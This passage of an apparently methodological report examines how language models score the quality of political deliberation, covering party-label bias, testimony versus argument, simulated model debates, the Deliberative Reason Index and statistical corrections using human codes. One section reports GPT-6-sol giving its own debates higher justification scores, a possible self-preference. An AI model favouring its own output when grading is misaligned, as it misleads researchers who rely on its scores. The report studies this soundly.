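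Labels can affect a model's scores even when the average effect is 0. If a model marks down speeches that don't fit their label, and half the speeches come from each party, the gains and losses cancel out. Researchers should report results separately for each original party and each label. *Polistemics* (2026), which tests how well models inform voters in Germany and the Netherlands, compares results under real and anonymous labels for each party.

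### Matching arguments for opposite conclusions

Swapping labels can't show whether a model undervalues certain arguments when it doesn't know who made them. This requires arguments of the same form for opposite conclusions, such as these two on the charge for cars:

> "We should bring in the charge. It will take cars off the road, and that means cleaner air for the whole city."

> "We should reject the charge. It will keep shoppers out of the centre, and that means fewer jobs for the whole city."

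Each argument has one demand, one complete link and an appeal to the whole city, so both should get a 2 for level of justification and a 2a for content. A single pair is weak evidence of bias, because one argument may be easier to follow. If a model gives lower scores to the same side across hundreds of pairs on many issues, that is good evidence of bias.

The obvious objection is that no two arguments match perfectly. Researchers can reduce the problem by having writers from both camps create the pairs and having coders with different politics check them. They can also use the same kinds of reason, such as jobs or health, for both conclusions. The set should include weak arguments too, because a model may score good arguments equally but overlook missing links on one side. (Whether the DQI itself favours some styles of speech is a separate question.)

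Invented arguments are tidier than real speeches, so researchers also need human codes for real speeches from each party. Coders from different parties should score the speeches without seeing any labels. Researchers can then compare how often the model misses disrespect, or finds it where the coders don't, in each party's speeches. A difference in average scores alone isn't evidence of bias, because one party may really give fewer reasons or show less respect.

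### Hiding the speaker

Removing names and parties stops a model from reacting to them directly, but it also removes context that coders need. To score respect for someone else's demand, coders have to know who made it. A joke about night workers may be friendly from a member who used to drive a night bus and contemptuous from someone else. In the Commons, "my honourable friend" refers to a member of the speaker's own party, so a warm remark that follows may be weak evidence of respect for opponents.

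Researchers can keep some of this context by replacing names with roles, such as "Speaker 1, who proposed the charge" and "Speaker 2, who opposes it". This shows who is answering whom without naming a party. Researchers would still have to add background that affects a remark's meaning, such as the member's old job.

Even then, a model may work out the speaker's party from the speech. *Large Language Models Outperform Expert Coders and Supervised Classifiers* reports that GPT-4 identified American politicians' party from a single social media post with 93% accuracy. *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations* (2026) extends this to ordinary users, including people on Reddit. In a debate on immigration or taxes, researchers often couldn't delete every phrase that hints at a party without deleting the argument too.

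The University of Zurich's *AI Evaluates Texts Without Bias* recommends scoring each speech with and without the source, which is a practical compromise. For level of justification, the score without the source is usually safer. For respect, someone should read the speeches whose scores change and decide whether the source's name supplied necessary context or only changed the standard the model applied.

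## Whether a high score means good deliberation

A model could treat every party alike and agree closely with trained coders, yet still give low scores to people who deliberate well if the codebook undervalues how they speak. The political theorists Iris Marion Young and Lynn Sanders raised this objection against deliberative theory in general, and it applies directly to the DQI.

### Testimony on the justification scale

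*Disentangling Diversity in Deliberative Democracy* (Bächtiger, Niemeyer and colleagues, 2010) summarises the objection. Sanders argues that calm, reasoned discussion suits a privileged few, and that many disadvantaged people don't speak that way. Young rejects the idea that reasonable debate has to be "polite, orderly, dispassionate, gentlemanly argument". Both want testimony, storytelling and rhetoric to count as well. Young adds that a measured tone can mislead, because people such as academics are good at sounding as if they had no interests of their own.

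Suppose a cleaner speaks in the city assembly about the charge on cars:

> "Drop this charge. I finish at three in the morning and the last bus goes at half past twelve, so I drive. When my car was in the garage last winter, I walked home along the ring road with my keys in my fist."

The speech gets a 1 for level of justification if the coder takes it as an illustration, and a 2 if the coder fills in the missing link, that the charge would punish people who have no other safe way home. It gets a 0 for content because it concerns the speaker's own group. Another member might say, "We should drop the charge, because it would take a larger share of income from low earners." That gets a 2 for level and probably a 2b for content, though the assembly learns less from it about night work.

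The 0 for group interest is also open to dispute. The political theorist Jane Mansbridge and her co-authors argue that self-interest is information about the common good. If people can't say what they stand to lose, a group is more likely to settle on a version of the common good that leaves them out.

### Replies and revisions

Three of the DQI's four inventors co-wrote the 2010 article, and they concede much of this. They also warn that if every kind of talk counts as deliberation, the word loses its meaning. They draw on Habermas's later work, in which all forms of communication may contribute to a decision, but people still need reasons to sort good claims from bad ones. Angry protesters may be making a sound moral claim, for example, but more anger won't show whether it is sound.

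They propose dividing a debate into stretches and expecting reasoned argument in at least one of them. The cleaner's story might come first, and another member might then use it to propose exempting anyone who drives after midnight. On this view, the story has contributed to the deliberation, and a low score for it alone is misleading.

Bächtiger and colleagues also acknowledge that coders using the justification scale check whether a speaker offers support and links it to a conclusion, but not whether the support is good. A clever speaker can therefore earn a high score by giving many arguments to hide a weak one. Ordinary speakers may score too low because they often leave out steps that everyone present understands.

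A 2009 revision of the DQI favours academic speech even more. The top level of its justification scale requires speakers to examine a problem in a "quasi-scientific way", according to *Bachtiger*, a wiki entry from the Deliberative Democracy Institute. The revision also measures equality by how much each person speaks. Gerber, Bächtiger and colleagues (2016), in *Deliberative Abilities and Influence in a Transnational Deliberative Poll (EuroPolis)*, used an updated DQI and a broader idea of quality that includes empathy and curiosity about other views. But Bächtiger, Gerber and Fournier-Tombs (2022) still list the substance of arguments, sincerity and sensitivity to context among the index's blind spots.

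The team that coded the Kansas broadband forums tried the obvious remedy, a code for storytelling, but dropped it because coders couldn't agree on it. Requiring high reliability can therefore leave out of the measure the kind of speech that Young wanted to include.

EuroPolis was a deliberative poll held in Brussels in 2009, in which a random sample of citizens from across the European Union received balanced information and discussed it in small groups. Some participants met all the standards, but working-class participants were less likely to. They may have had less practice at public argument, or the index may measure how middle-class people talk. Gerber and colleagues cite the sociologist Basil Bernstein, who held that the two classes use different codes of speech. Both explanations predict the same scores, so we can't tell from the scores which is right.

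### How a model could pass every reliability test

Suppose an assembly produces 100 speeches with equally good reasons, 50 as explicit arguments and 50 as testimony. Two people following the codebook give every argument a 2 and every piece of testimony a 1, and so does a model. They agree on 100% of the scores, and Cohen's kappa and Krippendorff's alpha are both 1. The scores stay the same when the model is run again, when models from other companies are used, and when the party labels are changed. Yet the people who gave testimony appear to deliberate half as well as the others.

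The tests don't detect the problem because each compares one application of the codebook with another. Checking for differential error doesn't reveal it either, because by the codebook's rules the model has made no errors on either group.

A model can make the problem worse by applying the rule's preference to thousands of assemblies without the unease that might lead a human coder to question the rule. It may also score polished prose higher regardless of the rule. Comparing its scores with human codes would reveal this bias only if the coders didn't share it. Researchers could test for it by writing the same reason as an argument and as testimony, having people who usually speak in each style check that the reason is the same, and then comparing the model's scores for the two versions.

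### Whether the scores predict anything

The DQI's inventors, Steiner, Bächtiger and colleagues, write in *Conclusion and research outlook* (2009) that successful reliability tests don't make the measure valid. Their evidence for validity is that the scores vary with the conditions and consequences that deliberative theory predicts. They don't claim to be certain that the DQI captures what philosophers mean by deliberation.

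Evidence of this kind shows a measure's criterion validity, which is how well it correlates with a relevant outcome outside the text. For example, a text-based measure of incivility has some criterion validity if its scores rise with how often people admit to being uncivil. The validity check on the Knesset codebooks doesn't provide such evidence, because it compared their scores with another model's ratings of the same transcripts.

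In *Textual indicators of deliberative dialogue*, Goddard and Gillespie also looked for such evidence for the 123 indicators in their review of research on online discussion, and rated criterion validity as low on the whole. A low rating can mean that an indicator was never tested, rather than that it failed a test. Researchers more often used the indicators as outcomes to explain than as predictors of anything else, and Goddard and Gillespie didn't count those cases as evidence. Their search dates from October 2020, so the review doesn't cover today's model coders.

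The review is more positive about whether indicators measure what they seem to measure. Eleven coders assigned each indicator to one of six dimensions of deliberation or to none, and 62% of the indicators did well on this test. But 74 of the 123 indicators belonged to rationality or civility and only three to equality, the dimension closest to Young's and Sanders's concerns. The coders' alpha was only 0.39, so even experts often disagreed about what an indicator measures.

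Gerber and colleagues offer some evidence in favour of the DQI. They found that participants in EuroPolis changed their opinions more often when the discussions contained rational justification. One would expect this if the scale captures something that matters to listeners, but a clever, misleading argument could have the same effect.

### Debates scored by models and people

Simulated debates allow a stricter test, because researchers can remove the discussion and see whether the scores fall. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* describes debates in which six copies of GPT-6-sol played South Korean citizens, three on each side of a policy question. Each copy spoke once per round for three rounds. Five debates on each of seven questions produced 630 turns.

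Claude Opus 5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-6-sol scored every turn, with the earlier discussion in the prompt. They used simplified DQI scales for justification, the common good and respect, plus a yes-or-no score for whether the speaker responded to a specific earlier point (reciprocity). Two of the researchers, both native Korean speakers, scored 105 of the turns without seeing the models' scores for them. The table shows weighted kappas.

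| Indicator | Two people | A person and Claude or Gemini | Claude and Gemini | GPT-6-sol and Claude | GPT-6-sol and Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Justification | 0.19 | 0.03–0.32 | 0.27 | 0.11 | 0.08 |
| Common good | 0.24 | 0.15–0.23 | 0.43 | 0.39 | 0.63 |
| Respect | 0.64 | 0.25–0.70 | 0.66 | 0.42 | 0.58 |
| Reciprocity | 0.28 | 0.27–0.59 | 0.71 | 0.45 | 0.56 |

The first two columns cover the 105 turns, and the others cover all 630. Only respect has fairly good agreement both between the two people and between Claude and Gemini. On the common good and reciprocity, the two models agree with each other much better than the people do. The people's scores for the common good averaged 0.93 and 0.59, while the models' averaged 1.21 and 1.48 on the same turns, so an ensemble of the two models would score it too high by either person's standard.

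GPT-6-sol gave the justification in its own debates an average score of 2.75, well above Claude's 1.80 and Gemini's 2.10. This looks like self-preference, a model's tendency to favour its own output, and the researchers excluded GPT-6-sol's scores from their main results. But GPT-6-sol may just be lenient about reasons. To tell which explanation is right, GPT-6-sol would have to score debates written by other models. Any bias didn't extend to every indicator, since GPT-6-sol's scores for the common good were close to Gemini's.

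The human scores don't establish how good the justifications were, because one person's average was 1.36 and the other's was 2.39. The two other models averaged somewhere in between. The trend is clearer, since both people and all three models scored justification lower in the last round than in the first.

### The same agents talking to themselves

The researchers then ran the debates again as monologues. Each agent still spoke three times, but saw only its own earlier turns. They also scored debates in which they reminded each agent of its position or had it argue that position in an opening turn. No agent changed sides in these debates. Each score is the average of Claude's and Gemini's scores.

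| Setting | Justification (0–3) | Common good (0–2) | Respect (0–2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 debates | 1.95 | 1.34 | 1.25 |
| Monologues by the same agents | 2.15 | 1.43 | 1.28 |
| 10 debates in which 47% of agents changed side | 1.94 | 1.31 | 1.25 |
| 30 debates in which no agent did | 1.98 | 1.24 | 1.95 |

The monologues scored at least as high as the debates on all three indicators, whichever model scored them, even though they contained no exchange. They weren't necessarily better than the debates. The difference for respect is tiny, and agents in a debate may give fewer reasons of their own because they spend part of each turn answering someone.

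Scoring speeches one by one makes this possible. If $s_i$ is the score of turn $i$, the score of a debate with $n$ turns is

$$\bar{s} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i$$

The coder may read everything that came before turn $i$, but $s_i$ does not depend on how anyone responds to that turn. A person speaking alone could therefore score highly by giving reasons, appealing to the common good and speaking politely of imaginary opponents.

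The same limitation affects civility. Goddard (2024) argues in *Assessing the quality of online dialogue* that a good discussion can include insults and other breaches of the norms if the participants repair them. If one member insults another, apologises and then answers the point properly, the insult lowers the average, which cannot show that the apology settled it.

Reciprocity is a partial remedy. It isn't defined for a monologue, and in the debates it rose from 0.70 in the first round to 0.94 in the last. But it measures only whether a speaker mentions someone else's point, and it was higher in debates where no agent changed sides (0.96) than in those where many did (0.85).

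Counting changes of mind doesn't clearly separate debates from monologues either. Across six models, 41% to 50% of agents changed sides in debates, compared with 39% to 44% in monologues. The experiment shows that a high average on these indicators isn't evidence that anyone listened. It doesn't show that human debates and monologues would also score alike, because people may talk to themselves differently from these agents.

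### The Deliberative Reason Index

In *How Deliberation Happens*, Niemeyer, Veri and colleagues (2023) measure the result of a discussion instead of the speeches. Their Deliberative Reason Index (DRI) is based on the idea that people who have reasoned together should understand how their disagreements about an issue lead to different choices, even if they don't agree on what to do.

Before and after the discussion, each participant privately rates about 20 to 40 statements, called considerations, on the issue and ranks a few policy options. In an Australian citizens' jury on a road through the Daintree rainforest, one consideration was that erosion from the road was permanently damaging coral reefs. The options ranged from surfacing the road to closing it.

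For every pair of participants $i$ and $j$, researchers calculate how closely their considerations correlate, $\rho(C_i, C_j)$, and how closely their preferences do, $\rho(P_i, P_j)$. The index depends on the average gap between the two, where $n_p$ is the number of pairs:

$$\text{DRI} = 1 - \frac{2}{n_p}\sum_{i<j}\left|\rho(C_i,C_j)-\rho(P_i,P_j)\right|$$

Suppose three members of the city assembly answer such a survey:

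| Pair | Before: considerations, preferences | Gap | After: considerations, preferences | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.6, −0.2 | 0.8 | 0.6, 0.5 | 0.1 |
| A and C | 0.1, 0.5 | 0.4 | −0.3, −0.4 | 0.1 |
| B and C | 0.3, 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.0, −0.1 | 0.1 |

The average gap falls from 0.5 to 0.1, so the DRI rises from 0 to 0.8. But the members agree less about what to do. The average correlation between their preferences falls from 0.3 to 0. A and B have discovered that they want similar things for similar reasons, and C now opposes A because the two see the issue differently.

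In the Daintree jury, the DRI rose from −0.07 to 0.49. Niemeyer and colleagues found a rise in 16 of 19 forums. In a Swedish study, the DRI rose in both groups that deliberated but not in the control group, which only took the surveys.

Conformity or information, rather than reasoning, could cause such a rise. Niemeyer and colleagues reply that if people simply conformed on what to do, their preferences would converge but their considerations would not, which would lower the index. People who still disagreed on both preferences and considerations also became more consistent. The researchers have less evidence against information as the cause, because participants read and hear from experts as well as deliberate, and the effects of information and deliberation are hard to separate.

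Another weakness of the DRI is that it gives a perfect score of 1 when everyone gives identical answers, even though nobody had any differences to work through. This happens because every correlation is 1 and every gap is 0. The index is therefore useful only alongside a measure of how much participants differed at the start.

### High procedural scores with little change in reasoning

In *The Deliberative Deficit*, Flechtner (2026) combines the DRI with such a measure of diversity and with AQuA, the automated score built from 20 indicators. He argues that scores for reasons and respect measure how participants talk, but not whether they reason together. His evidence comes from 1,980 runs with groups of five model agents, on 12 topics from real citizens' assemblies. In a third of the runs, the agents only answered the surveys.

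The agents' deliberations had an average AQuA score of 2.94, almost the same as the 2.98 for human participants in EuroPolis. When the agents were instructed to deliberate well, their DRI rose by about 0.03 more than in the runs without discussion, while DRI in the human assemblies rose by about 0.10. The agents also began with about a third of the human groups' diversity. In a pilot with 60 discussions, Flechtner gave agents personas based on real participants' views. This made them more diverse than the human groups, but their DRI didn't improve.

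The comparison supports his argument, but AQuA represents procedural measures poorly because of its odd weights, such as the penalty for genuine questions. The 95% intervals for the DRI gains also overlap, at −0.004 to 0.076 for the agents and 0.026 to 0.196 for people.

The survey prompt may also have kept Flechtner's agents from changing their answers more. After the discussion, it showed each agent its own earlier answers before asking for new ones. In the Korean simulations, one reminder of an agent's position cut GPT-6-sol's rate of changing sides from 48% to 0%.

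His results also don't show whether groups with higher procedural scores gain more on the DRI. Checking this would directly test criterion validity, and researchers could do it with human assemblies that have both transcripts and surveys.

### Why procedural measures are still worth having

The DRI can't replace the DQI in most places where people want to measure deliberation, because it needs surveys before and after a discussion, with statements written for each topic. Nobody surveyed the House of Commons this way before its 1998 debate on women's issues, and commenters under a news video come and go, so they are hard to survey twice. In such cases, researchers have only the text to analyze.

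Young's objection also applies to the DRI. Flechtner acknowledges that the index does not measure power, recognition or forms of communication other than argument. The group's answers could become more consistent even if the cleaner gave up trying to speak after two interruptions.

How people treat each other also matters regardless of the result. A chair who mocks the cleaner wrongs her even if the assembly reaches a well-reasoned decision. Explicit insults are among the easier things to code, and a facilitator can use a low score for respect to see what went wrong and when. Flechtner himself keeps procedural quality as one of three conditions for deliberation, alongside a gain in the DRI and real diversity.

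Bächtiger and colleagues suggest that low scores for justification deserve more confidence than high ones, because the right form is necessary for a good argument but not sufficient. This holds only if the coder recognises the form. A low score is therefore good evidence of weak justification when a minister had time to prepare and offered no reason, but poor evidence when someone answered with a story.

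A high score is easiest to interpret by comparing it with scores from similar settings. There is no accepted threshold for good deliberation, so Bächtiger and Lindell propose using best-practice cases from parliaments and citizens' forums as benchmarks. An assembly that scores as high as a well-run forum on the same scales has probably met similar standards of reason-giving and courtesy, but a survey would be needed to find out whether its members learned anything from one another.

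## How coding errors change the conclusions drawn from the scores

Comparing the scores of two parties, or of two assemblies, works only if the coder makes the same mistakes on both. Suppose that half of party A's speeches and half of party B's contain a full justification. A model finds 90% of the justifications in party A's speeches and 80% of those in party B's. In both parties, it also sees a full justification in 10% of the speeches that have none. If $p$ is the true share, $s$ the share of justifications the model finds and $f$ its rate of false alarms, the model reports a share of

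$$q = ps + (1-p)f$$

For party A this is $0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.1 = 0.50$, and for party B it is $0.5 \times 0.8 + 0.5 \times 0.1 = 0.45$. The five-point gap is false, even though the model codes about 90% of party A's speeches and 85% of party B's correctly. The gap would not be statistically significant with 500 speeches per party. It would be with 2,000, where the 95% interval runs from about 2 to 8 points, because coding more speeches narrows the interval without correcting the error in the estimate.

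Coding errors distort a comparison between two parties less when the error rates are the same for both. If the model reports a feature in a share $s$ of the speeches that contain it and a share $f$ of those that don't, the reported gap between the parties is $(s-f)(p_A-p_B)$, where $p_A$ and $p_B$ are the true shares of each party's speeches that contain the feature. When $s$ is 90% and $f$ is 10%, a real gap of ten points shrinks to eight, but a gap of zero stays at zero.

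*Benchmark Illusion* (Yang and Wang, 2026) shows the same contrast in a simulated drug trial with 10,000 patients, where a coder reads medical notes for side effects. The drug's true effect is 1.0 on the scale of a logistic regression. The least accurate of three coders makes random mistakes in 15% of cases, but its estimate of 0.62 is the closest to the truth. A second coder is right 93.6% of the time, but its errors are mostly missed side effects among patients who took the drug, and its estimate is 0.37. A third is about as accurate as the second but mostly misses side effects in the comparison group, and its estimate is 1.43.

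### Published findings with a different coder

Yang and Wang also recoded the texts from two published studies. One was a trial of a literacy programme for American first- and second-graders, in which trained people had scored pupils' essays for claim, evidence and conclusion, a task similar to coding the DQI's level of justification. The programme's effect on social studies essays was 0.44 with the human scores and ranged from 0.19 to 0.35 with scores from eight models. All eight effects were positive and significant, so the conclusion that the programme improved the essays still held, but the size of the effect depended heavily on the model. Agreement with the human scores was a poor guide to which model would come closest to the human estimate. The model whose scores correlated best with the human scores (0.73) gave a fairly small effect, while the one that came closest to the human estimate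 had a correlation of 0.65.

Models reproduced the second study's finding less consistently. That study used crowd workers' codes to show that Russian state television credits officials for good economic news and blames bad news on outside forces. Some models' codes showed the same pattern, but others reversed it, making officials appear more likely to be blamed for bad news.

Stolwijk, Boukes and Trilling (2025) ran such a test on deliberative quality in *Are generative AI text annotations systematically biased?* They had four models recode the hand-coded YouTube replies that Boukes had earlier used to compare discussion under satire with discussion under other news videos. The models were GPT-4o, Qwen2.5 72B and two sizes of Llama, all now old. Each model was given five prompts. One followed the original codebook, three reworded it or changed its punctuation, and the fifth came from another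 team's instructions for crowd workers.

Their detailed results cover rationality in 2,459 replies. Of the 19 combinations of model and prompt, 16 had an accuracy of 84% or 85%, and the other three all used the smallest model. This accuracy is unimpressive, since always answering "no" would have been right 82% of the time in the earlier comparison of methods on similar comments. Combinations with similar accuracy also differed widely in how many replies they labelled rational. Only four of the 19, all using the larger Llama, gave a share that did not differ significantly from the human one. GPT-4o and Qwen found too few rational replies with the codebook prompts, and models found more with the other team's prompt.

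The researchers then correlated rationality with genre. The human codes showed no significant difference in rationality between replies to satire and other replies. In every model's codes, replies to satire were more rational, and for most combinations the correlation differed significantly from the human one. A researcher who used only a model could easily have published a finding about satire that the human codes don't support.

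### Telling random error from systematic error

If 20 coders each differ from the human codes on 15% of replies, they may be making random errors independently, or they may share an interpretation that differs from the human one. To distinguish these possibilities, Stolwijk and colleagues counted how many of their 20 combinations matched the human code on each reply. All 20 matched on about 20% of replies, and at least 15 matched on about 80%.

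With independent random errors, all 20 would match on only $0.85^{20}$, or about 4%, of replies, and at least 15 would match on about 93%. The real models therefore agreed unanimously with people too often, but also had too many replies on which a large number of them disagreed with people. To find out what could produce this pattern, the researchers simulated four groups of 20 coders:

1. Coders that start from the human codes and change a random 15% of them.
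2. The same, except that they make no mistakes on the "easy" replies, the 20% that every real model coded as people did.
3. Coders that start from the models' most common answer and change a random 15%.
4. The same as the third group, but with no mistakes on the easy replies.

The fourth group fitted best. On the harder replies, the models' codes follow a common pattern, and each model deviates from it more or less at random.

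The common reading may still be right. Human codes for rationality are noisy, and where the human coder was wrong, models that coded the reply correctly appear to share an error. Such noise would also make any real link between satire and rationality look weaker. Stolwijk and colleagues reply that they found similar results for easier concepts, such as whether a comment is conservative. That strengthens their case, but for rationality the safest conclusion is that the finding depends on the coder.

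Researchers usually choose the model and prompt with the best F1, but Stolwijk and colleagues found that a higher F1 did not mean less bias in later results. They measured bias as how far the correlation between genre and a model's scores was from the correlation between genre and human scores. F1 and bias were unrelated across all concepts, and within single concepts such as rationality, combinations of model and prompt with a higher F1 tended to have more bias.

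The result for rationality has a simpler possible explanation. The human correlation was indistinguishable from zero, and a coder that labels replies almost at random will also produce a correlation near zero, so it will show little bias by this measure even though its labels are useless. GPT-4o with the other team's prompt was one exception to the pattern. Its F1 of 0.69 matched its best result with any prompt, and its correlation did not differ significantly from the human one. A high F1 does not guarantee a correct conclusion, but these results are no reason to choose a worse coder in the hope of less bias.

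### How often conclusions change

*Large Language Model Hacking* measures how common such changes are. Its title refers to wrong conclusions that result from the choice of model, prompt or settings, whether or not the researcher intends them. The team behind it took 37 coding tasks from 21 social science datasets, had 18 models produce 13 million labels, and tested 2,361 hypotheses with them. Each hypothesis compares two groups of texts, for example whether Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones. A conclusion counted as wrong in three cases:

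- The human codes show no significant difference, but the model's codes do. For GPT-4o, this happened for 26% of such hypotheses.
- The human codes show a significant difference, but the model's codes don't (32%).
- Both show a significant difference, but in opposite directions (4% of the hypotheses with a significant difference in the human codes).

When hypotheses with and without a real difference count equally, GPT-4o's labels led to a wrong conclusion 31% of the time. The smallest models' labels did so about 50% of the time, close to the 53% for random labels. Even when GPT-4o's labels gave the right direction, the estimated difference was off by 40% on average.

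These rates partly reflect a strict definition. If the human codes give a p-value of 0.06 and the model's codes give 0.04, the model's conclusion counts as wrong, although the evidence is almost the same. False positives were most common near the 0.05 threshold, where the rate approached 70%. But errors also occurred far from the threshold, and the estimates changed little when the team allowed for uncertainty in the human results. Models newer than GPT-4o may do better, though the gains from larger models were already shrinking.

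Across tasks, a higher F1 generally went with fewer wrong conclusions, unlike in the YouTube data. But the link was weak in some tasks, and in one of them a model with an F1 of 0.93 still led to the wrong conclusion half the time. Agreement among human coders did not predict the risk of a wrong conclusion. So neither F1 nor human agreement, the figures researchers usually report as validation, can show whether a particular comparison will give the right conclusion.

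### Correcting the estimate with human codes

Researchers can fix the two-party example without improving the model, if people code a random sample of each party's speeches. The sample shows how far the model's average is from the human average, and the researcher adds this difference to the model's result. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, give the formula for a mean:

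$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\hat y_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\left(y_j - \hat y_j\right)$$

The first term is the model's average over the $N$ speeches that only the model has coded. The second is the average of human code minus model code over the $n$ speeches that both have coded. The 95% interval is

$$\hat\theta \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{Var}(y-\hat y)}{n} + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(\hat y)}{N}}$$

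Suppose that people correctly code 200 of each party's 2,000 speeches. In party A's sample, the model should miss about ten justifications and wrongly code ten that aren't there, so the average difference (human minus model codes) is 0 and the estimate stays at 50%. In party B's sample, it should miss about 20 and wrongly code ten. The average difference is $(20-10)/200$, or 5 points, which raises party B's estimate from 45% to 50%, so the expected gap between the parties is again zero.

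The variance of the differences is 0.10 for party A and about 0.15 for party B, so the interval for the gap extends roughly 8 points either way. Using only the 200 human codes per party, it would extend about 10 points. Adding the model's codes therefore narrows the interval as much as about 130 more human codes per party would.

The corrected interval is much wider than the 3 points either way calculated from the model's codes alone. It includes a gap of 5 points, so the researcher can't conclude that the parties are equal. If party A really did justify its demands 5 points more often, this design would detect the gap only about a quarter of the time. Having the model code more speeches hardly helps. Even with an unlimited number, the interval would be about 7 points either way, and narrowing it to 5 would take about 380 human codes per party.

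The correction must be made separately for each party. A pooled sample would show an average difference of 2.5 points, and adding that to both parties' results would leave the false gap between them unchanged.

### What the correction assumes

The method assumes nothing about the model's accuracy, but *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (Song, Kluger and colleagues, 2026) sets out three conditions for using it. First, the human-coded speeches must be a random sample of the speeches under study. If coders skip long or confusing speeches, the sample will understate the model's mistakes. Second, researchers must not use these human codes to build the model, because its errors on them would then be unusually small. Choosing a prompt by its results on those 200 speeches creates a milder form of the same problem. Third, the information the model needs must be available for every speech.

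Design-based supervised learning, from Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, relaxes the first condition. Speeches can have different chances of selection for human coding, as long as researchers know each chance and none is zero. The method replaces each speech's code with

$$\tilde y_i = \hat g_i + \frac{R_i}{\pi_i}\left(y_i - \hat g_i\right)$$

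Here $\hat g_i$ is a prediction of the human code, based on the model's code and other information about the speech. $R_i$ is 1 if a person coded the speech and 0 otherwise, and $\pi_i$ is the speech's chance of being selected for human coding. The researcher then uses $\tilde y_i$ as the outcome in an ordinary regression, for example on party and gender.

Suppose each speech has a one-in-ten chance of being selected for human coding and the prediction is the model's code. A justification that the model missed gets a value of $0 + 10 \times (1-0) = 10$, and a false alarm gets $1 + 10 \times (0-1) = -9$. These values make no sense as scores for single speeches, but they work on average because each mistake that people find represents the ten they could expect to find by coding every speech.

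When a code is rare, it helps to give the speeches likely to contain it a higher chance of being coded by people. Researchers could have people code a random half of the speeches that the model marks as disrespectful and a random 5% of the rest, then weight each speech by the inverse of its chance of selection to correct the imbalance. They can't do this with speeches that someone picked because they looked interesting, since nobody knows what chance each speech had of being picked.

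### How well the corrections work

Egami and colleagues tested a model that detected misinformation with 78% accuracy. Its estimate of the share of misinformation was off by 9 points, and its 95% interval almost never contained the true share. After they corrected the estimate using 100 human codes, it was right on average, and its interval contained the true share 96% of the time. The typical error was 4.3 points, compared with 5.0 for the human codes alone. On toxic comments, where the model was right only 57% of the time, the corrected estimate's typical error was 4.9 points, barely below the 5.0 for the human codes alone.

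*Large Language Model Hacking* reports less positive results from testing 21 ways of using a limited number of human codes. Mixing them with the model's codes without a correction left the false positive rate at 30% to 38%. Using 100 human codes alone reduced it to about 10%. A method that sends people the texts the model is most likely to get wrong, then corrects for the uneven sampling, reached the intended 5% with as few as 100 human codes. Design-based supervised learning also cut false positives considerably. But the corrections missed more real differences than the uncorrected mixture did, by up to 60 percentage points. On average, using 1,000 human codes alone gave the fewest wrong conclusions, at about 20%.

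The two results can be reconciled because Egami and colleagues measured how far estimates were from the truth, while the other team counted decisions about significance, where a wide interval often means a missed effect. In the second set of tests, 1,000 human codes could also make up as much as 70% of a dataset, which leaves a model little to add. A good model should add more for a parliament with hundreds of thousands of speeches. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera (2026), in *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research*, also found that correction restored valid results but made estimates less precise, in data where the choice of model could reverse the sign of an effect. They recovered much of the lost precision by combining several open models before the correction.

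With a poor model, the simple correction can be worse than ignoring the model. Suppose that 5% of speeches are disrespectful, and a model finds 80% of them but wrongly flags 10% of the others. It reports 13.5%. The correction removes this bias, but the false alarms add so much noise that the interval is about 1.4 times as wide as with the human codes alone. *PPI++* (2023) solves this with a weight $\lambda$ between 0 and 1:

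$$\hat\theta_\lambda = \bar y_n + \lambda\left(\bar{\hat y}_N - \bar{\hat y}_n\right)$$

The first term is the human average. The bracket is the model's average over the speeches that only it has coded, minus its average over the human-coded ones. A weight of 0 leaves only the human average, and a weight of 1 gives the original correction. In this example the best weight is about 0.28, which makes the interval about a tenth narrower than with human codes alone. Many DQI codes are this rare, so their gains are likely to be similarly small.

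### What the correction can't repair

The correction moves the model's result toward what the human coders would have reported for the whole collection. If the coders are biased, the correction will reproduce their bias, and the confidence interval will not account for it. Suppose that 50% of each party's speeches contain full justifications, but the coders overlook a tenth of party B's, perhaps because they react to the party's name, as coders did in the Austrian experiment. They would then report 45% for party B, and the correction would introduce a false gap of 5 points even if the model had correctly reported 50% for both parties. More codes from the same people would narrow the confidence interval around the false gap without reducing the gap.

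The same problem arises when coders disagree about the standard, as the two people in the Commons thesis did on counterarguments. A corrected estimate of the share of contributions that earn the top score would be close to 47.5% or 1%, depending on whose codes the researcher used. Both estimates could have valid confidence intervals that don't overlap.

When such differences follow social groups, *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (Mehrotra, Visokay and Gligorić, 2026) proposes a separate corrected estimate for each group of coders. The method collects more human codes from the groups whose codes the model predicts worst. On offensive comments, this slightly reduced the error for people aged 50 and over, from 5.6 to 5.2 percentage points, but raised the average error across age groups from 3.9 to 6.0. Someone still has to decide whose judgment should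 count, but separate estimates show how much the answer depends on who is judging.

Nakamura and colleagues suggest using bounds when some texts have no single right code. Suppose that 45% of party A's speeches and 40% of party B's clearly contain a full justification, and another 10% of each party's speeches could be coded either way. The true share is then between 45% and 55% for party A and between 40% and 50% for party B, so party A's share could be anywhere from 5 points lower than party B's to 15 points higher. To avoid reviewing every speech, researchers can estimate how many are ambiguous from disagreement among models, then correct that estimate using a random sample that people have checked. However, the bounds are too wide to be useful if many speeches are ambiguous.

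All these methods apply to averages, regression coefficients and similar summaries of many texts. They don't identify which of party B's speeches the model miscoded, so an assembly can't use them to correct one member's score. They also apply only to the collection the human-coded sample came from. If the model changes, or next year's debates cover a subject on which it makes different mistakes, people have to code a new sample.

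## Validation standards before scores inform a public decision

How much evidence a model coder needs depends on how people will use its scores. A corrected average is enough for a city that only wants to know whether its assembly gave more reasons this year than last, but a platform that moves the best comments to the top of the page needs each comment's score to be right.

### What public bodies use now

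No government, parliament or citizens' assembly appears to have published an evaluation of a language model that scores deliberative quality in an official process. Governments do use models to sort citizens' responses by topic. The best-documented examples are two British tools for public consultations, in which a ministry invites comments on a proposal and may receive more than 100,000 answers. The government's Incubator for AI built Consult, and the Department for Transport and the Alan Turing Institute built the Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT).

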